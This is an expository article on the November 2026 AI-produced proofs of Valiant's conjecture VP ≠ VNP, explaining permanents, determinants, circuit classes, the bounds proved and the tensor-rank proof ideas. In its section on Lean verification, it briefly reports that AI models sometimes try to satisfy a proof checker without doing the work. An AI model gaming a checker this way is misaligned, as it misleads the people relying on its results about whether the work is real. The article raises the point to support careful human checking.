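# What the 2026 proofs of VP ≠ VNP mean for the permanent, the determinant and arithmetic circuit lower bounds

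## What are the permanent and the determinant, and what did Valiant conjecture?

The permanent and the determinant are two polynomials in the entries of a square matrix. They consist of the same products and differ only in their plus and minus signs. The determinant is a basic tool of linear algebra, and computers evaluate it quickly even for large matrices. The best known exact methods for computing the permanent take roughly twice as much work with each row added to the matrix. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that additions and multiplications alone cannot produce the permanent of an n×n matrix in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n. The conjecture, written VP ≠ VNP, became the central problem of algebraic complexity theory, the study of how many arithmetic operations a polynomial requires. AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI independently proved it in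 November 2026, and the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) described both proofs a day after their release, in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

### The same products with different signs

To form one of the products, pick one entry from each row so that no two picks share a column, and multiply the picked entries. Such a choice amounts to a permutation σ of the column numbers, with row i contributing its entry in column σ(i). For an n×n matrix A with entries a(i,j), and with the sums running over all permutations σ,

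per(A) = Σ a(1,σ(1)) · a(2,σ(2)) · … · a(n,σ(n))

det(A) = Σ sgn(σ) · a(1,σ(1)) · a(2,σ(2)) · … · a(n,σ(n))

Here sgn(σ) is −1 if it takes an odd number of swaps to get from the natural order to σ, and +1 otherwise.

The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) has two products, 1·4 = 4 and 2·3 = 6. Its permanent is 4 + 6 = 10 and its determinant is 4 − 6 = −2. The matrix with rows (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9) has six products. The even permutations give 1·5·9 = 45, 2·6·7 = 84 and 3·4·8 = 96, which add up to 225. The odd permutations give 3·5·7 = 105, 2·4·9 = 72 and 1·6·8 = 48, which also add up to 225. The permanent is therefore 225 + 225 = 450 and the determinant is 225 − 225 = 0.

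Expanding either polynomial directly for an n×n matrix means forming n! products (n factorial, or 1·2·…·n). That is 3,628,800 products for a 10×10 matrix and about 2.4 billion billion for a 20×20 one. Gaussian elimination avoids this work for the determinant, because subtracting a multiple of one row from another leaves the determinant unchanged. In the 2×2 example, subtracting three times the first row from the second gives the rows (1, 2) and (0, −2), and the determinant is still −2. But the permanent changes from 10 to −2, so elimination does not preserve it.

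The permanent has a more modest shortcut, a formula that Herbert Ryser published in 1963. For each set of columns, the formula adds up the entries of each row within those columns and multiplies the row sums together, with a minus sign if the number of columns left out is odd. The permanent is the total over all sets. For the 2×2 example, this gives (1+2)(3+4) − 1·3 − 2·4 = 10. Bürgisser (2024) states in *Completeness classes in algebraic complexity theory* that the formula takes about n²·2ⁿ operations and that the fastest known algebraic algorithms rely on it. At n = 20 that is about 420 million operations, far fewer than 20!, but the number still grows exponentially with n.

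The permanent is useful for counting. If a matrix has a row for each worker and a column for each job, with a 1 where the worker can do the job and a 0 elsewhere, then each product in the permanent is 1 or 0. The permanent is the sum of these products, so it equals the number of ways to give every worker a different job they can do.

### Circuits, formulas and branching programs

A claim that no fast method exists needs a definition of "method". Algebraic complexity theory uses three main definitions, and the polynomial (x + y)⁴ + z⁴ is large enough to show how they differ.

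An arithmetic circuit starts from variables and constants and applies additions and multiplications one at a time, and it can reuse any intermediate result. Its size is the number of operations. For example, a circuit of size 6 can compute (x + y)⁴ + z⁴ by adding x and y, squaring the sum twice, squaring z twice, and adding the two results.

A formula can use each intermediate result only once, so one has to write out (x+y)(x+y)(x+y)(x+y) + z·z·z·z, which takes 11 operations. No formula for this polynomial uses fewer. The polynomial has degree 4 in each of its three variables, and each occurrence of a variable can raise the degree in that variable by at most one. A formula therefore needs at least 12 occurrences of variables as inputs, and joining 12 inputs into one output takes 11 operations.

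An algebraic branching program is a layered directed graph that runs from a source to a sink. Each edge has an affine label, which is a sum of constant multiples of variables plus a constant. The program's output is the sum, over all paths from source to sink, of the product of the labels along each path. The example needs two separate paths of four edges each, with every edge labelled x + y on one path and z on the other. Evaluated layer by layer, the program takes 8 operations: one addition for the label x + y, three multiplications along each path, and one addition at the sink.

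The order 6, 8, 11 is typical. A circuit can multiply two large intermediate results, so it can reach degree 4 in two steps by squaring a square. A branching program multiplies only by edge labels, so the degree rises by at most one per layer. Branching programs still have an advantage over formulas, because many paths can run through the same vertex and its value needs computing only once. With w vertices in each layer, each new layer multiplies the number of paths by up to w but adds only about w² operations. Evaluating such a program amounts to multiplying a chain of matrices.

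Without a limit on the degree, a formula can need far more operations than a circuit. Bürgisser's example is x^d, which takes d − 1 operations as a formula and about log₂ d as a circuit. For d = 1,024, the formula takes 1,023 operations and the circuit takes 10.

### How to compute a determinant without dividing

Gaussian elimination takes about n³ operations, which might seem to settle that determinants have small circuits. It does not, because elimination involves division. On a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) it subtracts c/a times the first row from the second and arrives at a·(d − (c/a)·b). The end result is the polynomial ad − bc, but the intermediate quantity c/a is not a polynomial, and no circuit of additions and multiplications can produce it. (Elimination also has to exchange rows when a happens to be 0, and a circuit has no means of testing for that.)

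In 1973, Volker Strassen found a general method for removing divisions. It replaces each quotient with the first terms of a power series such as 1/(1−u) = 1 + u + u² + …, which can stop at degree n because the determinant has no terms of higher degree. Bürgisser gives the size of the resulting circuit as about n⁵.

Berkowitz's algorithm of 1984 avoids division from the start. It computes a slightly larger object, the characteristic polynomial p(x) = det(xI − A), where I is the identity matrix and x a new variable. The constant term of p is det(A) if n is even and −det(A) if n is odd. Soltys, in *Berkowitz's Algorithm and Clow Sequences*, sets out the steps. Cut A into its corner entry a, the rest of its first row R, the rest of its first column S, and the remaining block M, which is one size smaller. Let q be the characteristic polynomial of M. An identity due to Samuelson expresses p through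 q:

p(x) = (x − a)·q(x) − R·adj(xI − M)·S

The adjugate, adj, is a matrix of smaller determinants, but this particular one can be written using only powers of M and the coefficients of q. Multiplying the coefficients of q by a certain matrix then gives those of p. The first column of that matrix is 1, −a, −RS, −RMS, −RM²S and so on, and each further column repeats these numbers one place lower than the column before. The same rule then applies to M, and so on until only a single entry is left.

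On the 3×3 matrix above, a = 1, R = (2, 3), S = (4, 7), and M has rows (5, 6) and (8, 9). This gives RS = 29 and RMS = 409. The block M has the characteristic polynomial x² − 14x − 3, and the step from q to p is

```
|    1     0     0 |     |   1 |     |   1 |
|   −1     1     0 |     | −14 |     | −15 |
|  −29    −1     1 |  ·  |  −3 |  =  | −18 |
| −409   −29    −1 |                 |   0 |
```

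So p(x) = x³ − 15x² − 18x. The constant term is 0, which agrees with the direct expansion.

This computation consists entirely of matrix products. Bürgisser puts the total at about n⁴ operations for an n×n matrix, or 160,000 for a 20×20 matrix, up to a constant factor. The method works in any number system with addition, subtraction and a multiplication in which order does not matter.

Soltys also explains why such a method can exist. When multiplied out, Berkowitz's matrix products contain many more terms than the n! of the determinant, but the surplus terms cancel because they come in pairs of equal size and opposite sign. For a 3×3 matrix, the product a(1,2)·a(2,2)·a(2,1) appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Computing the larger sum and letting the surplus cancel takes less computation than computing the right terms one by one. Without the signs, as in the permanent, these pairs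 double instead of cancelling.

### Four classes of polynomials

Valiant's theory concerns how the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute a family of polynomials, such as the n×n determinants for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, grows with n. The number of variables and the degree must both stay below a fixed power of n. The degree condition excludes polynomials like x to the power 2ⁿ, which can be computed by squaring n times.

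A family is in VF if its members have formulas of polynomial size, meaning size below a fixed power of n. It is in VBP if they have branching programs of polynomial size, and in VP if they have circuits of polynomial size. The V stands for Valiant. VP is the algebraic notion of "easy". Berkowitz's algorithm places the determinant in VBP, and therefore in VP, because branching programs can multiply matrices efficiently.

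The fourth class, VNP, allows one very long summation at the end. A family f is in VNP if there is a family g in VP with

f(x) = Σ g(x, e), summed over all e in {0,1}ᵐ,

where the number m of extra variables is at most polynomial in n. Each summand is cheap, but there are 2ᵐ of them. Ryser's formula has this shape, and so it puts the permanent in VNP. Let e(j) be 1 if column j belongs to the chosen set and 0 if not, and take

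g = (2e(1) − 1) · … · (2e(n) − 1) · (product over all rows i of the sum over j of e(j)·a(i,j)).

The first group of factors supplies the sign and the second supplies the row sums. The formula for g takes only about 2n² operations. More generally, Valiant showed in *Reducibility by Algebraic Projections* that VNP is the same class whether g is required to have a small formula or just a small circuit. The name VNP echoes NP, the class of yes-or-no problems whose solutions are easy to check. Bürgisser calls the name a bit unfortunate, since a sum over all cases is closer to counting solutions than to finding one.

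The classes form a chain:

VF ⊆ VBP ⊆ VP ⊆ VNP

The first inclusion holds because any formula can be converted into a branching program. Placing two branching programs side by side between a common source and sink adds their polynomials, and placing one after the other multiplies them. The second inclusion holds because a circuit can evaluate a branching program layer by layer. The third follows from setting m = 0.

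The three smaller classes cannot differ very much in power, because a circuit of size s for a polynomial of degree d can be converted into a formula of size (sd)^O(log d), where O(log d) means at most a constant times log d. For a family in VP, the formula has size n^O(log n). This bound is quasi-polynomial, which means it grows faster than any fixed power of n but much more slowly than 2ⁿ. No such conversion was ever known for VNP.

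### Projection and completeness

Valiant compared polynomials using projections. A polynomial f is a projection of g if substituting variables and constants for the variables of g turns g into f. For example, xy + z is a projection of the 2×2 determinant, because the matrix with rows (x, z) and (−1, y) has determinant xy + z. It is also a projection of the 2×2 permanent, because replacing −1 with 1 gives a matrix whose permanent is xy + z. Substitution requires no arithmetic operations, so a small circuit for g gives a small circuit for f. A family is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every family in the class is a projection of it, with at most a polynomial increase in size. A complete family is therefore as hard to compute as any family in the class, up to that polynomial increase.

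Valiant proved two theorems of this kind in 1979. One is that the determinant is universal, meaning that every polynomial with a small formula is a projection of a small determinant. Bürgisser gives a sharper version, in which a polynomial whose formula has s operations is a projection of a determinant with s + 1 rows.

The proof turns paths in a graph into permutations, as the example xy + z shows. Its graph has an edge x from the source to a middle vertex, an edge y from there to the sink, and an edge z directly from source to sink. The two paths give xy and z. Merging the source and sink into a single vertex closes each path into a cycle, and every other vertex is then given a loop labelled −1. The label of the edge from vertex i to vertex j becomes the matrix entry in row i and column j. Every permutation splits into cycles, so the determinant of this matrix is a sum over all ways of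 covering the vertices with separate cycles. In this graph, each cover consists of one former path plus the loops at the vertices that the path misses. The factors −1 from the loops offset the differences in sign between permutations, so all paths come out with the same sign. For xy + z, the matrix has rows (z, x) and (y, −1), and its determinant is −(xy + z). Exchanging the columns removes the minus sign and gives the matrix of the previous example.

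The same construction works for any branching program. The eight-vertex program for (x + y)⁴ + z⁴ becomes a 7×7 determinant with entries x + y, z and constants. The determinant also has small branching programs, so it is complete for VBP, and a polynomial has a small branching program exactly when it can be written as a small determinant, up to polynomial factors in size. *The Existential Theory of the Reals with Summation Operators* (2024) lists the determinant's completeness for the larger class VP as unknown. The lecture notes *Determinant versus permanent* state that it becomes complete if quasi-polynomial size is allowed throughout, which gives the class VQP.

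Valiant also proved that the permanent is complete for VNP over every field whose characteristic is not 2. A field is a number system with the four usual operations, and its characteristic is the smallest number of 1s that add up to 0, or zero if no number of them does, as with the rational numbers. If g has a formula with fewer than s operations, then the sum of g(x, e) over all e is a projection of the 6s×6s permanent.

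The difficulty here is the summation. The construction starts with the graph for g, now without signs. Several edges may carry the label e(i), and they must all take the same value, 0 or 1. A cycle cover that uses at least one of these edges contributes only when e(i) = 1, so it should count once. A cover that uses none of them contributes for both values, so it should count twice. In the proof as Bürgisser presents it, one adds a ring-shaped graph for each e(i), built so that it can be completed in exactly one way if the cover uses an edge labelled e(i) and in two ways if it uses none. A three-vertex connector ties each edge of the ring to an edge labelled e(i), with weights chosen so that the covers using only one of the two tied edges cancel out.

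One of the weights in that connector is ½, which does not exist in characteristic 2, where 2 equals 0. The more basic reason for the exception is that −1 and +1 are the same number in characteristic 2, so the signs in the determinant have no effect and the permanent equals the determinant. This is also why the permanent and determinant have the same parity in the examples above: 10 and −2 are both even, and so are 450 and 0. Since the two polynomials are equal over such fields, Berkowitz's algorithm puts the permanent in VP there. VNP still has complete families over these fields, including the Hamilton cycle polynomial, which keeps only the products in the permanent whose permutation is a single cycle through all n indices. So Valiant's conjecture makes sense over every field, but it is a statement about the permanent only outside characteristic 2.

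### The conjecture in two forms

Valiant's conjecture is usually stated as VP ≠ VNP. Outside characteristic 2, the permanent is VNP-complete, so the conjecture is equivalent to the claim that the permanent has no polynomial-size circuits. If it had them, every family in VNP would have them too, by substitution.

The other form of the conjecture, which does not involve computation, is that one cannot write the n×n permanent as the determinant of an m×m matrix with affine entries if m is polynomial in n. The smallest possible m is called the determinantal complexity of the permanent. Because the determinant is complete for VBP, this form is equivalent to VBP ≠ VNP.

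VP ≠ VNP implies the determinant form. If the permanent were a determinant of polynomial size, feeding the entries of that matrix into Berkowitz's circuit would give a polynomial-size circuit for the permanent, as Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) points out. The reverse implication is not known. If VP and VNP were equal, the permanent would have polynomial-size circuits, but converting circuits to formulas, and then to determinants, guarantees only a determinant of size n^O(log n), which is more than polynomial. The determinant form could therefore hold even if VP and VNP were equal. *An overview of mathematical issues arising in the Geometric complexity theory approach* (2009) makes the same reservation about a strengthened determinant form, which implies VBP ≠ VNP but does not immediately imply VP ≠ VNP.

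Papers differ on which problem they call "permanent versus determinant". *A primer on the closure of algebraic complexity classes under factoring* (2025) uses "Permanent versus Determinant" for VP versus VNP, while *A note on VNP-completeness and border complexity* (2021) uses "determinant versus permanent" for the separation of VBP from VNP. The November 2026 proofs show that VP ≠ VNP, the stronger statement, which implies VBP ≠ VNP.

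## What exactly do the November 2026 proofs establish?

To prove Valiant's conjecture, it is enough to show that the smallest circuits for the permanent grow faster than every fixed power of n. Each of the November 2026 proofs gives a more specific result, an explicit function of n that is a lower bound on the number of operations for all large enough n.

Anthropic published *VP ≠ VNP over every field* on 23 November, with its AI model Claude as the sole author. As Faisal reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026), an internal research model found the result, wrote the 70-page paper and produced a formal proof for a computer to check. Anthropic researchers helped with the presentation. OpenAI's *VP and VNP are different* followed 3 hours and 47 minutes later, according to the release times in 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). The 30-page paper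 comes from an internal model that OpenAI did not name. OpenAI's change log dates the result to 6 November, but the company leaves priority for mathematicians to decide. On 24 November OpenAI released another paper, *Circuit lower bounds for Hamiltonian cycle and the permanent*, with a bound that grows faster than the bounds in both earlier papers.

Aaronson gives the two bounds of 23 November, and Zhou's *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) gives the bound of 24 November. Here and below, log is to base 2.

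| Paper | Polynomial | Fields | Operations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 23 November | n×n permanent | characteristic other than 2 | 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)) |
| OpenAI, 23 November | n×n permanent | characteristic other than 2 | 2^Ω((log n)^(5/4)) |
| OpenAI, 24 November | n×n permanent | characteristic other than 2 | 2^Ω((log n)²/(log log n)²) |
| OpenAI, 24 November | n×n Hamiltonian cycle polynomial | every field | 2^Ω((log n)²/(log log n)²) |

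### How to read the bounds

The letter Ω stands for an unspecified constant factor. Written out, Anthropic's theorem is that there are a constant c > 0 and a threshold n₀ such that, for every n ≥ n₀, every arithmetic circuit for the n×n permanent has at least

2^(c·(log n)^(4/3))

operations. Since 2^(log n) = n, this equals n^(c·(log n)^(1/3)). A polynomial has a fixed exponent, whereas the exponent here grows with n. It grows slowly, but it eventually passes 5, 100 and every other fixed number, so circuits of polynomial size cannot exist. In the same notation, the exponent grows like (log n)^(1/4) in OpenAI's bound of 23 November and like log n/(log log n)² in its bound of 24 November.

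The theorems rule out a single fast procedure for matrices of every size, and they also rule out having a separate small circuit for every n, even if the circuits have nothing in common. The circuits may use any constants from the field without having to compute them, including constants that nobody knows how to find. Allowing division would not help either, because Strassen's method removes it while increasing the circuit's size by only a polynomial factor.

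All three bounds lie below n^(log n), or 2^((log n)²), so they don't rule out circuits of quasi-polynomial size for the permanent. Nobody has found such circuits, and the ones from Ryser's formula have exponential size.

OpenAI's bound of 23 November grows the most slowly, but according to 新智元 it also holds for border complexity, the circuit size needed to compute polynomials arbitrarily close to the target polynomial. Getting arbitrarily close can take less computation than computing the target exactly. For example, writing x²y as a combination of cubes of linear expressions takes three cubes, but ((x + εy)³ − x³)/(3ε) uses only two and approaches x²y as ε shrinks to 0. OpenAI's theorem rules out polynomial-size circuits that get arbitrarily close to the permanent in this way without computing it exactly.

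### The Hamiltonian cycle polynomial and characteristic 2

A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip through a graph that visits every vertex exactly once. The Hamiltonian cycle polynomial keeps only those products of the permanent whose permutation is such a cycle through all of 1, …, n. For n = 3 there are two of them, and the polynomial is

a(1,2)·a(2,3)·a(3,1) + a(1,3)·a(3,2)·a(2,1).

For the matrix with rows (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), the polynomial equals 2·6·7 + 3·8·4 = 180. An n×n matrix gives (n−1)! products, so a 10×10 matrix gives 362,880, a tenth as many as its permanent has. If a(i,j) is 1 when a one-way road leads from town i to town j and 0 otherwise, the polynomial counts the round trips that visit every town exactly once.

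In characteristic 2, the permanent equals the determinant, so the result concerns the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial instead. All cycles through n elements have the same sign, so inserting the determinant's signs only multiplies this polynomial by +1 or −1 and does not make it easier to compute. The polynomial is also VNP-complete in characteristic 2, so VP ≠ VNP over such a field means exactly that it has no polynomial-size circuits. OpenAI's theorem of 24 November gives an explicit rate at which the circuit size must grow.

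Outside characteristic 2, a bound of this kind for Hamiltonian cycles carries over to the permanent almost unchanged. The permanent is VNP-complete, so the n×n Hamiltonian cycle polynomial is a projection of a permanent with at most nᵏ rows, for some fixed k. Since log(nᵏ) = k·log n, the larger matrix changes only the constant inside the Ω.

Over finite fields, different polynomials can take the same values everywhere. In the field with two elements, for example, x² and x agree at both 0 and 1. The theorems concern circuits that compute the polynomial itself as a formal expression. As Zhou points out, matching its values on inputs of 0 and 1 is a different problem.

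### The best bound before November 2026

The previous best lower bound for general circuits dated from 1983 and was barely more than linear in the number of variables. It built on Strassen's 1973 theorem that computing the n powers x₁ᵈ, …, xₙᵈ together takes at least n·log d multiplications.

The proof works by counting solutions. Over the complex numbers, the equations x₁ᵈ = 1, …, xₙᵈ = 1 have dⁿ common solutions, because each variable has d possible values. If a circuit computes all the powers with t multiplications, introducing a new variable for the result of each multiplication turns these equations into a system of t quadratic equations and some linear ones. By Bézout's theorem, such a system has at most 2ᵗ solutions if it has finitely many. So 2ᵗ must be at least dⁿ, and t must be at least n·log₂ d. For n = 10 and d = 1,024, this gives 100 multiplications, exactly the number needed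 to square each variable ten times in a row.

Strassen's theorem concerns n outputs at once. In 1983 Walter Baur and Strassen extended it to single polynomials by showing that one can turn any circuit for a polynomial into a circuit that computes all its first partial derivatives and uses only a constant factor more operations. The derivatives of x₁ᵈ + … + xₙᵈ are d·x₁^(d−1), …, d·xₙ^(d−1), and computing these together takes about n·log d multiplications. Computing the sum of powers therefore takes at least a constant fraction of that number. With d = n, this gives a lower bound of order n log n for a polynomial of degree n in n variables.

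Counting solutions cannot prove a lower bound above N·log d because, again by Bézout's theorem, N equations of degree at most d in N variables have at most dᴺ isolated solutions. The n×n permanent has n² variables and degree n, so its limit is n² log n. 新智元 reports that no lower bound for the permanent had exceeded this level in more than forty years. For a 1,000×1,000 matrix, the limit is about 10 million operations, only ten times the number of entries.

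### The bounds in numbers

The table expresses each bound as a power of n, with every hidden constant set to 1, to give an idea of how the bounds compare.

| n | Anthropic, 23 November | OpenAI, 23 November | OpenAI, 24 November | n² log n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^10 | n^2.2 | n^1.8 | n^0.9 | n^2.3 |
| 2^100 | n^4.6 | n^3.2 | n^2.3 | n^2.1 |
| 2^1,000 | n^10 | n^5.6 | n^10 | n^2.0 |
| 2^1,000,000 | n^100 | n^32 | n^2,500 | n^2.0 |

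At n = 2^10 = 1,024 the old expression, n² log n, is still the largest. OpenAI's bounds are below n², so they are weaker than the trivial bound, which holds because a circuit has to read all n² entries. Anthropic's bound passes n² log n a little above n = 4,000, and OpenAI's bound of 23 November does so near n = 10 million. The bound of 24 November does so only near n = 2^86, because its divisor (log log n)² keeps it small at first. It overtakes Anthropic's bound for good only near n = 2^980, which is why the two are level in the row for 2^1,000. A matrix that large has no physical meaning, since the observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms.

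These crossing points depend heavily on the choice of constant. If c in Anthropic's bound were 1/10 instead of 1, the bound would reach n^10 at n = 2^1,000,000 rather than at n = 2^1,000.

For a 10×10 matrix, the table's formulas with constant 1 give 31, 22 and 13 operations, in column order. But any circuit for this permanent needs at least 99 operations to combine its 100 entries, and Ryser's formula takes about 100,000. The theorems don't narrow that range, because they apply only from some threshold n₀ onwards. They would remain true even if the first million permanents in the family were replaced with the zero polynomial. A 200-operation circuit for the 10×10 permanent would be astonishing, but it would not contradict any of them. The theorems rule out a polynomial upper bound on circuit size that holds for all n.

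### What the computer checked

Both papers of 23 November come with proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs so that a computer can check every step. Anthropic's Lean code has about 73,000 lines in 324 files, by Faisal's count. 新智元 reports that OpenAI's has about 440,000 lines and covers only exact circuits. The extension to border complexity is proved only in the paper.

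Lean verifies that the proof is valid for the theorem as stated in the code. Human readers have to check that this is the theorem in the paper, with standard definitions and no extra assumptions. For instance, if the code defined a circuit so that it could use each intermediate result only once, the theorem would look the same but would be about formulas, a much weaker kind of computation. This check is far shorter than the proof because readers need only the final statement and the definitions behind it, such as those of the permanent, a circuit and its size, and can skip the thousands of intermediate lemmas.

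Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post from eleven days before the proofs, gives the general advice to test AI-written Lean code before relying on it, because Lean has had a soundness bug (a flaw that could let it accept an invalid proof) and AI models sometimes look for ways to satisfy a checker without doing the work. The post also gives evidence of the value of formal proofs. About 45% of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October came with Lean code. Three of the papers were later retracted because of a sign error, and none of those three had Lean code. Aaronson considers the Lean certificates for VP ≠ VNP well above the standard of proof that journals normally require.

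Other experts have commented mainly on the result's importance. On the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow ranked Anthropic's theorem as the year's most important in the field so far. According to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), Tom Gur of the University of Cambridge told *New Scientist* that the advance went far beyond earlier techniques, and that it remains to be seen how widely the new tools apply.

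Zhou, at Tsinghua University, has since derived VP ≠ VNP again, over every field, using geometric methods from other OpenAI manuscripts of 24 November. The polynomials in this proof are built from a graph of k points in which every pair is connected. A labelling gives each connection one of q labels. Each point has a separate variable for every combination of labels on its connections, so each labelling selects one variable per point. The polynomial adds up the products of the selected variables over all labellings. For k = 3, it is the trace of a product of three q×q matrices. With ten points and two labels, it has 5,120 variables and 2^45, or about 35 trillion, products.

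For a family of this kind with N variables, Zhou proves a lower bound of 2^Ω((log N)^(3/2)/(log log N)^(1/4)). If the constant hidden by the Ω is 1, the bound is about N^18 at N = 2^1,000 and N^470 at N = 2^1,000,000. It holds even for circuits that only approximate the polynomial and may also produce unwanted terms of other degrees. Zhou's bound grows faster than either bound of 23 November, but more slowly than OpenAI's bound of 24 November.

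## How do the proofs show that every small circuit fails?

A lower bound has to cover every possible circuit, so the argument begins with a property that all small circuits share. Any polynomial with a small circuit can also be written as a sum of comparatively few simple pieces, and linear algebra can measure how simple those pieces are. The remaining task is to find polynomials in VNP that cannot be written as such a sum.

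### From a circuit to low-rank terms

Suppose that the variables of a polynomial fall into k groups and that every product in the polynomial contains exactly one variable from each group. The permanent has this form, with one group for each row of the matrix. The coefficients of such a polynomial form a k-dimensional array, or tensor, with one index, called a leg, for each group.

If the tensor has two legs, it is a matrix and has a rank. If it has more, we can still make a matrix by dividing the legs into two sets, one to index the rows and the other the columns. Such a division is called a cut, and the rank of the matrix is called the flattening rank across the cut. This rank is 1 if the polynomial is a product of two factors, one in the variables on each side of the cut, and at most R if the polynomial is a sum of R such products. A cut is balanced if each side has at least a third of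 the legs.

Zhou uses a decomposition from an OpenAI manuscript. If a circuit with s operations computes a polynomial with coefficient tensor T, then T is a sum of tensors T(A), one for each balanced cut A. Each T(A) has flattening rank at most C·(s+1)(k+1)² across the cut A, where C is a fixed constant. There are at most 2ᵏ cuts, so when k is small, a small circuit gives a sum of few terms, each of low rank.

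The proof first splits every intermediate result of the circuit into its parts of degree 0, 1, …, k, which multiplies the number of operations by at most about (k+1)². It then walks from the output towards the inputs. At an addition, the walk continues to both summands. At a multiplication, it continues to the factor of larger degree and sets the other factor aside as a multiplier. The walk stops once the degree is at most 2k/3.

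If k = 9 and the output is a product of a factor of degree 8 and one of degree 1, the walk continues to the factor of degree 8. If that factor is a product of two factors of degree 4, the walk moves to one of them and stops, since 4 is less than 6. The output is then g·h, where g has degree 4 and h, the product of everything set aside, has degree 4 + 1 = 5. The walk cannot skip the range between k/3 and 2k/3, because a factor followed from a degree above 2k/3 has at least half that degree, which is more than k/3.

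The output is thus a sum of products g·h, with at most one product for each place where the walk can stop. A factor g of degree 4 may contain some terms with variables from groups 1, 2, 3, 4 and others from groups 1, 2, 3, 5. Sorting the terms by their groups splits each product into pieces of rank 1 across balanced cuts, and collecting the pieces for the same cut gives T(A).

The decomposition limits only ranks, so the multipliers h may be extremely hard to compute. A polynomial that is a short sum of low-rank terms therefore need not have a small circuit, but a proof that T is not such a sum still rules out small circuits.

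### Why high rank across every cut is not enough

If all the terms had low rank across the same cut, it would be enough to find a T with high rank across that cut, because the rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks. But different terms can have low rank across different cuts, and their sum can then have high rank across all of those cuts.

Four groups of q variables each are enough to show this. Write x·y for x(1)y(1) + … + x(q)y(q), and take the polynomial

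f = (x·y)(z·w) + (x·z)(y·w).

The first product has rank 1 across the cut that separates x and y from z and w. The second has rank 1 across the cut that separates x and z from y and w. For q = 2, using x and y for the rows and z and w for the columns, the tensor of f becomes

```
| 2  0  0  1 |
| 0  1  0  0 |
| 0  0  1  0 |
| 1  0  0  2 |
```

This matrix has determinant 3, so it has full rank, 4, over the rational numbers. The cut between {x, z} and {y, w} gives the same matrix. The only other balanced cut, between {x, w} and {y, z}, gives rank 3. For general q, the first two cuts give rank q² and the third gives rank q(q+1)/2.

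With q = 100, the ranks are 10,000, 10,000 and 5,050. But a circuit for f needs only four sums of the type x·y, two multiplications and an addition, or 8q − 1 = 799 operations. Checking the cuts one at a time would make f look complicated, although it is a sum of two terms of rank 1. A proof therefore has to rule out all mixtures of terms with different cuts at once.

### Sums over the labels of a graph

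Zhou's hard polynomials are the sums over labellings described above, in which every pair of the k points is connected and each connection carries one of q labels. Mathematicians call them state sums, and the same definition works for other graphs. Each point supplies one leg of the tensor.

State sums belong to VNP because the labels can be written in binary as a string of bits e, and a short formula can compute the summand g(x, e). At each point, the formula selects the right variable by adding up all the point's variables, each multiplied by a factor that is 1 if the variable's labels agree with e and 0 if they do not. This factor is a product of terms e(i) and 1 − e(i). Multiplying the results for all points gives g(x, e). VNP allows a sum over all values of e, which covers all labellings. For ten points and two labels, e has 45 bits and the formula takes about 74,000 operations. In general,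 with N variables in total, e has at most (k/2)·log N bits.

In a state sum, every connection that crosses a cut contributes a factor of q to the flattening rank. A balanced cut of ten points leaves at least four on each side, so it crosses at least 4·6 = 24 of the 45 connections. The flattening rank is therefore at least q^24, whereas each point has only q^9 variables.

The choice of graph matters because a small circuit can take advantage of a balanced cut that crosses few connections. If k points form a ring, the state sum is the trace of a product of k matrices of size q×q. For a ring of 100 points, the cut that puts every second point on the same side crosses all 100 connections and gives rank q^100. But a cut into two arcs crosses only two connections, so a circuit can compute the sum by multiplying the matrices one after another. OpenAI proved on 24 November that multiplying two q×q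 matrices takes a number of operations that grows like q^(9/4) (Aaronson 2026, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*), so the whole ring takes only about 100·q^(9/4). In a complete graph, where every pair of points is connected, every balanced cut crosses many connections.

### The asymptotic spectrum

Handling all cuts together requires a measure of tensors that behaves like a rank but does not depend on one particular cut. Volker Strassen developed a theory of such measures between 1986 and 1991. Vrana and Zuiddam (2026) summarize it in *The asymptotic spectrum of tensors is connected*.

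The theory compares tensors with the same number of legs. A tensor S is a restriction of T if applying a linear map to each leg of T separately can produce S. The direct sum of two tensors places them in separate diagonal blocks of a larger tensor. Their Kronecker product pairs up their indices leg by leg. For matrices, this replaces each entry of the first matrix with a copy of the second multiplied by that entry. The Kronecker product of a state sum with itself has the same graph, but with q² labels on each connection instead of q.

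A spectral point is a function that assigns a non-negative number to each tensor, is additive under direct sums and multiplicative under Kronecker products, never increases under restriction, and equals 1 on the tensor whose only entry is 1. Flattening ranks are spectral points. The asymptotic spectrum is the set of all spectral points.

Strassen's main theorem is that high Kronecker powers of T can be restricted to equally high powers of S, with negligible overhead, exactly when f(S) ≤ f(T) for every spectral point f. It follows that the largest value of f(T) over the spectrum equals the asymptotic rank of T, which is the growth rate, per Kronecker factor, of the number of simple products needed to write large powers of T as a sum.

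Each one-leg flattening rank of the tensor for multiplying two 2×2 matrices is 4, but the tensor's asymptotic rank is 2^ω, where ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication. Since ω = 9/4, the asymptotic rank is about 4.76, so some spectral point must give a value above 4. On 2 November, Vrana and Zuiddam wrote that ω would be 2 if the spectral points constructed by then were the only ones for tensors with three legs. Later that month, OpenAI's manuscripts introduced new spectral points, and Zhou's circuit bounds use the same construction.

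A spectral point f also satisfies f(S + T) ≤ f(S) + f(T) for tensors S and T of the same format. This is because their entry-by-entry sum is a restriction of their direct sum, since a linear map on each leg can place the two blocks on top of each other. If f is small on every tensor that has low rank across at least one balanced cut, but large on some state sum, then that state sum cannot be a short sum of such tensors, even if different terms use different cuts. An ordinary flattening rank does not give this bound because it is guaranteed to be small only for terms that have low rank across its own cut.

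### Two cases and a diagonalization

According to Lance Fortnow's second-hand outline on the Computational Complexity blog, Anthropic's proof uses a variant of Strassen's asymptotic spectrum to divide the problem into two cases. A rank argument settles one, and a diagonalization settles the other.

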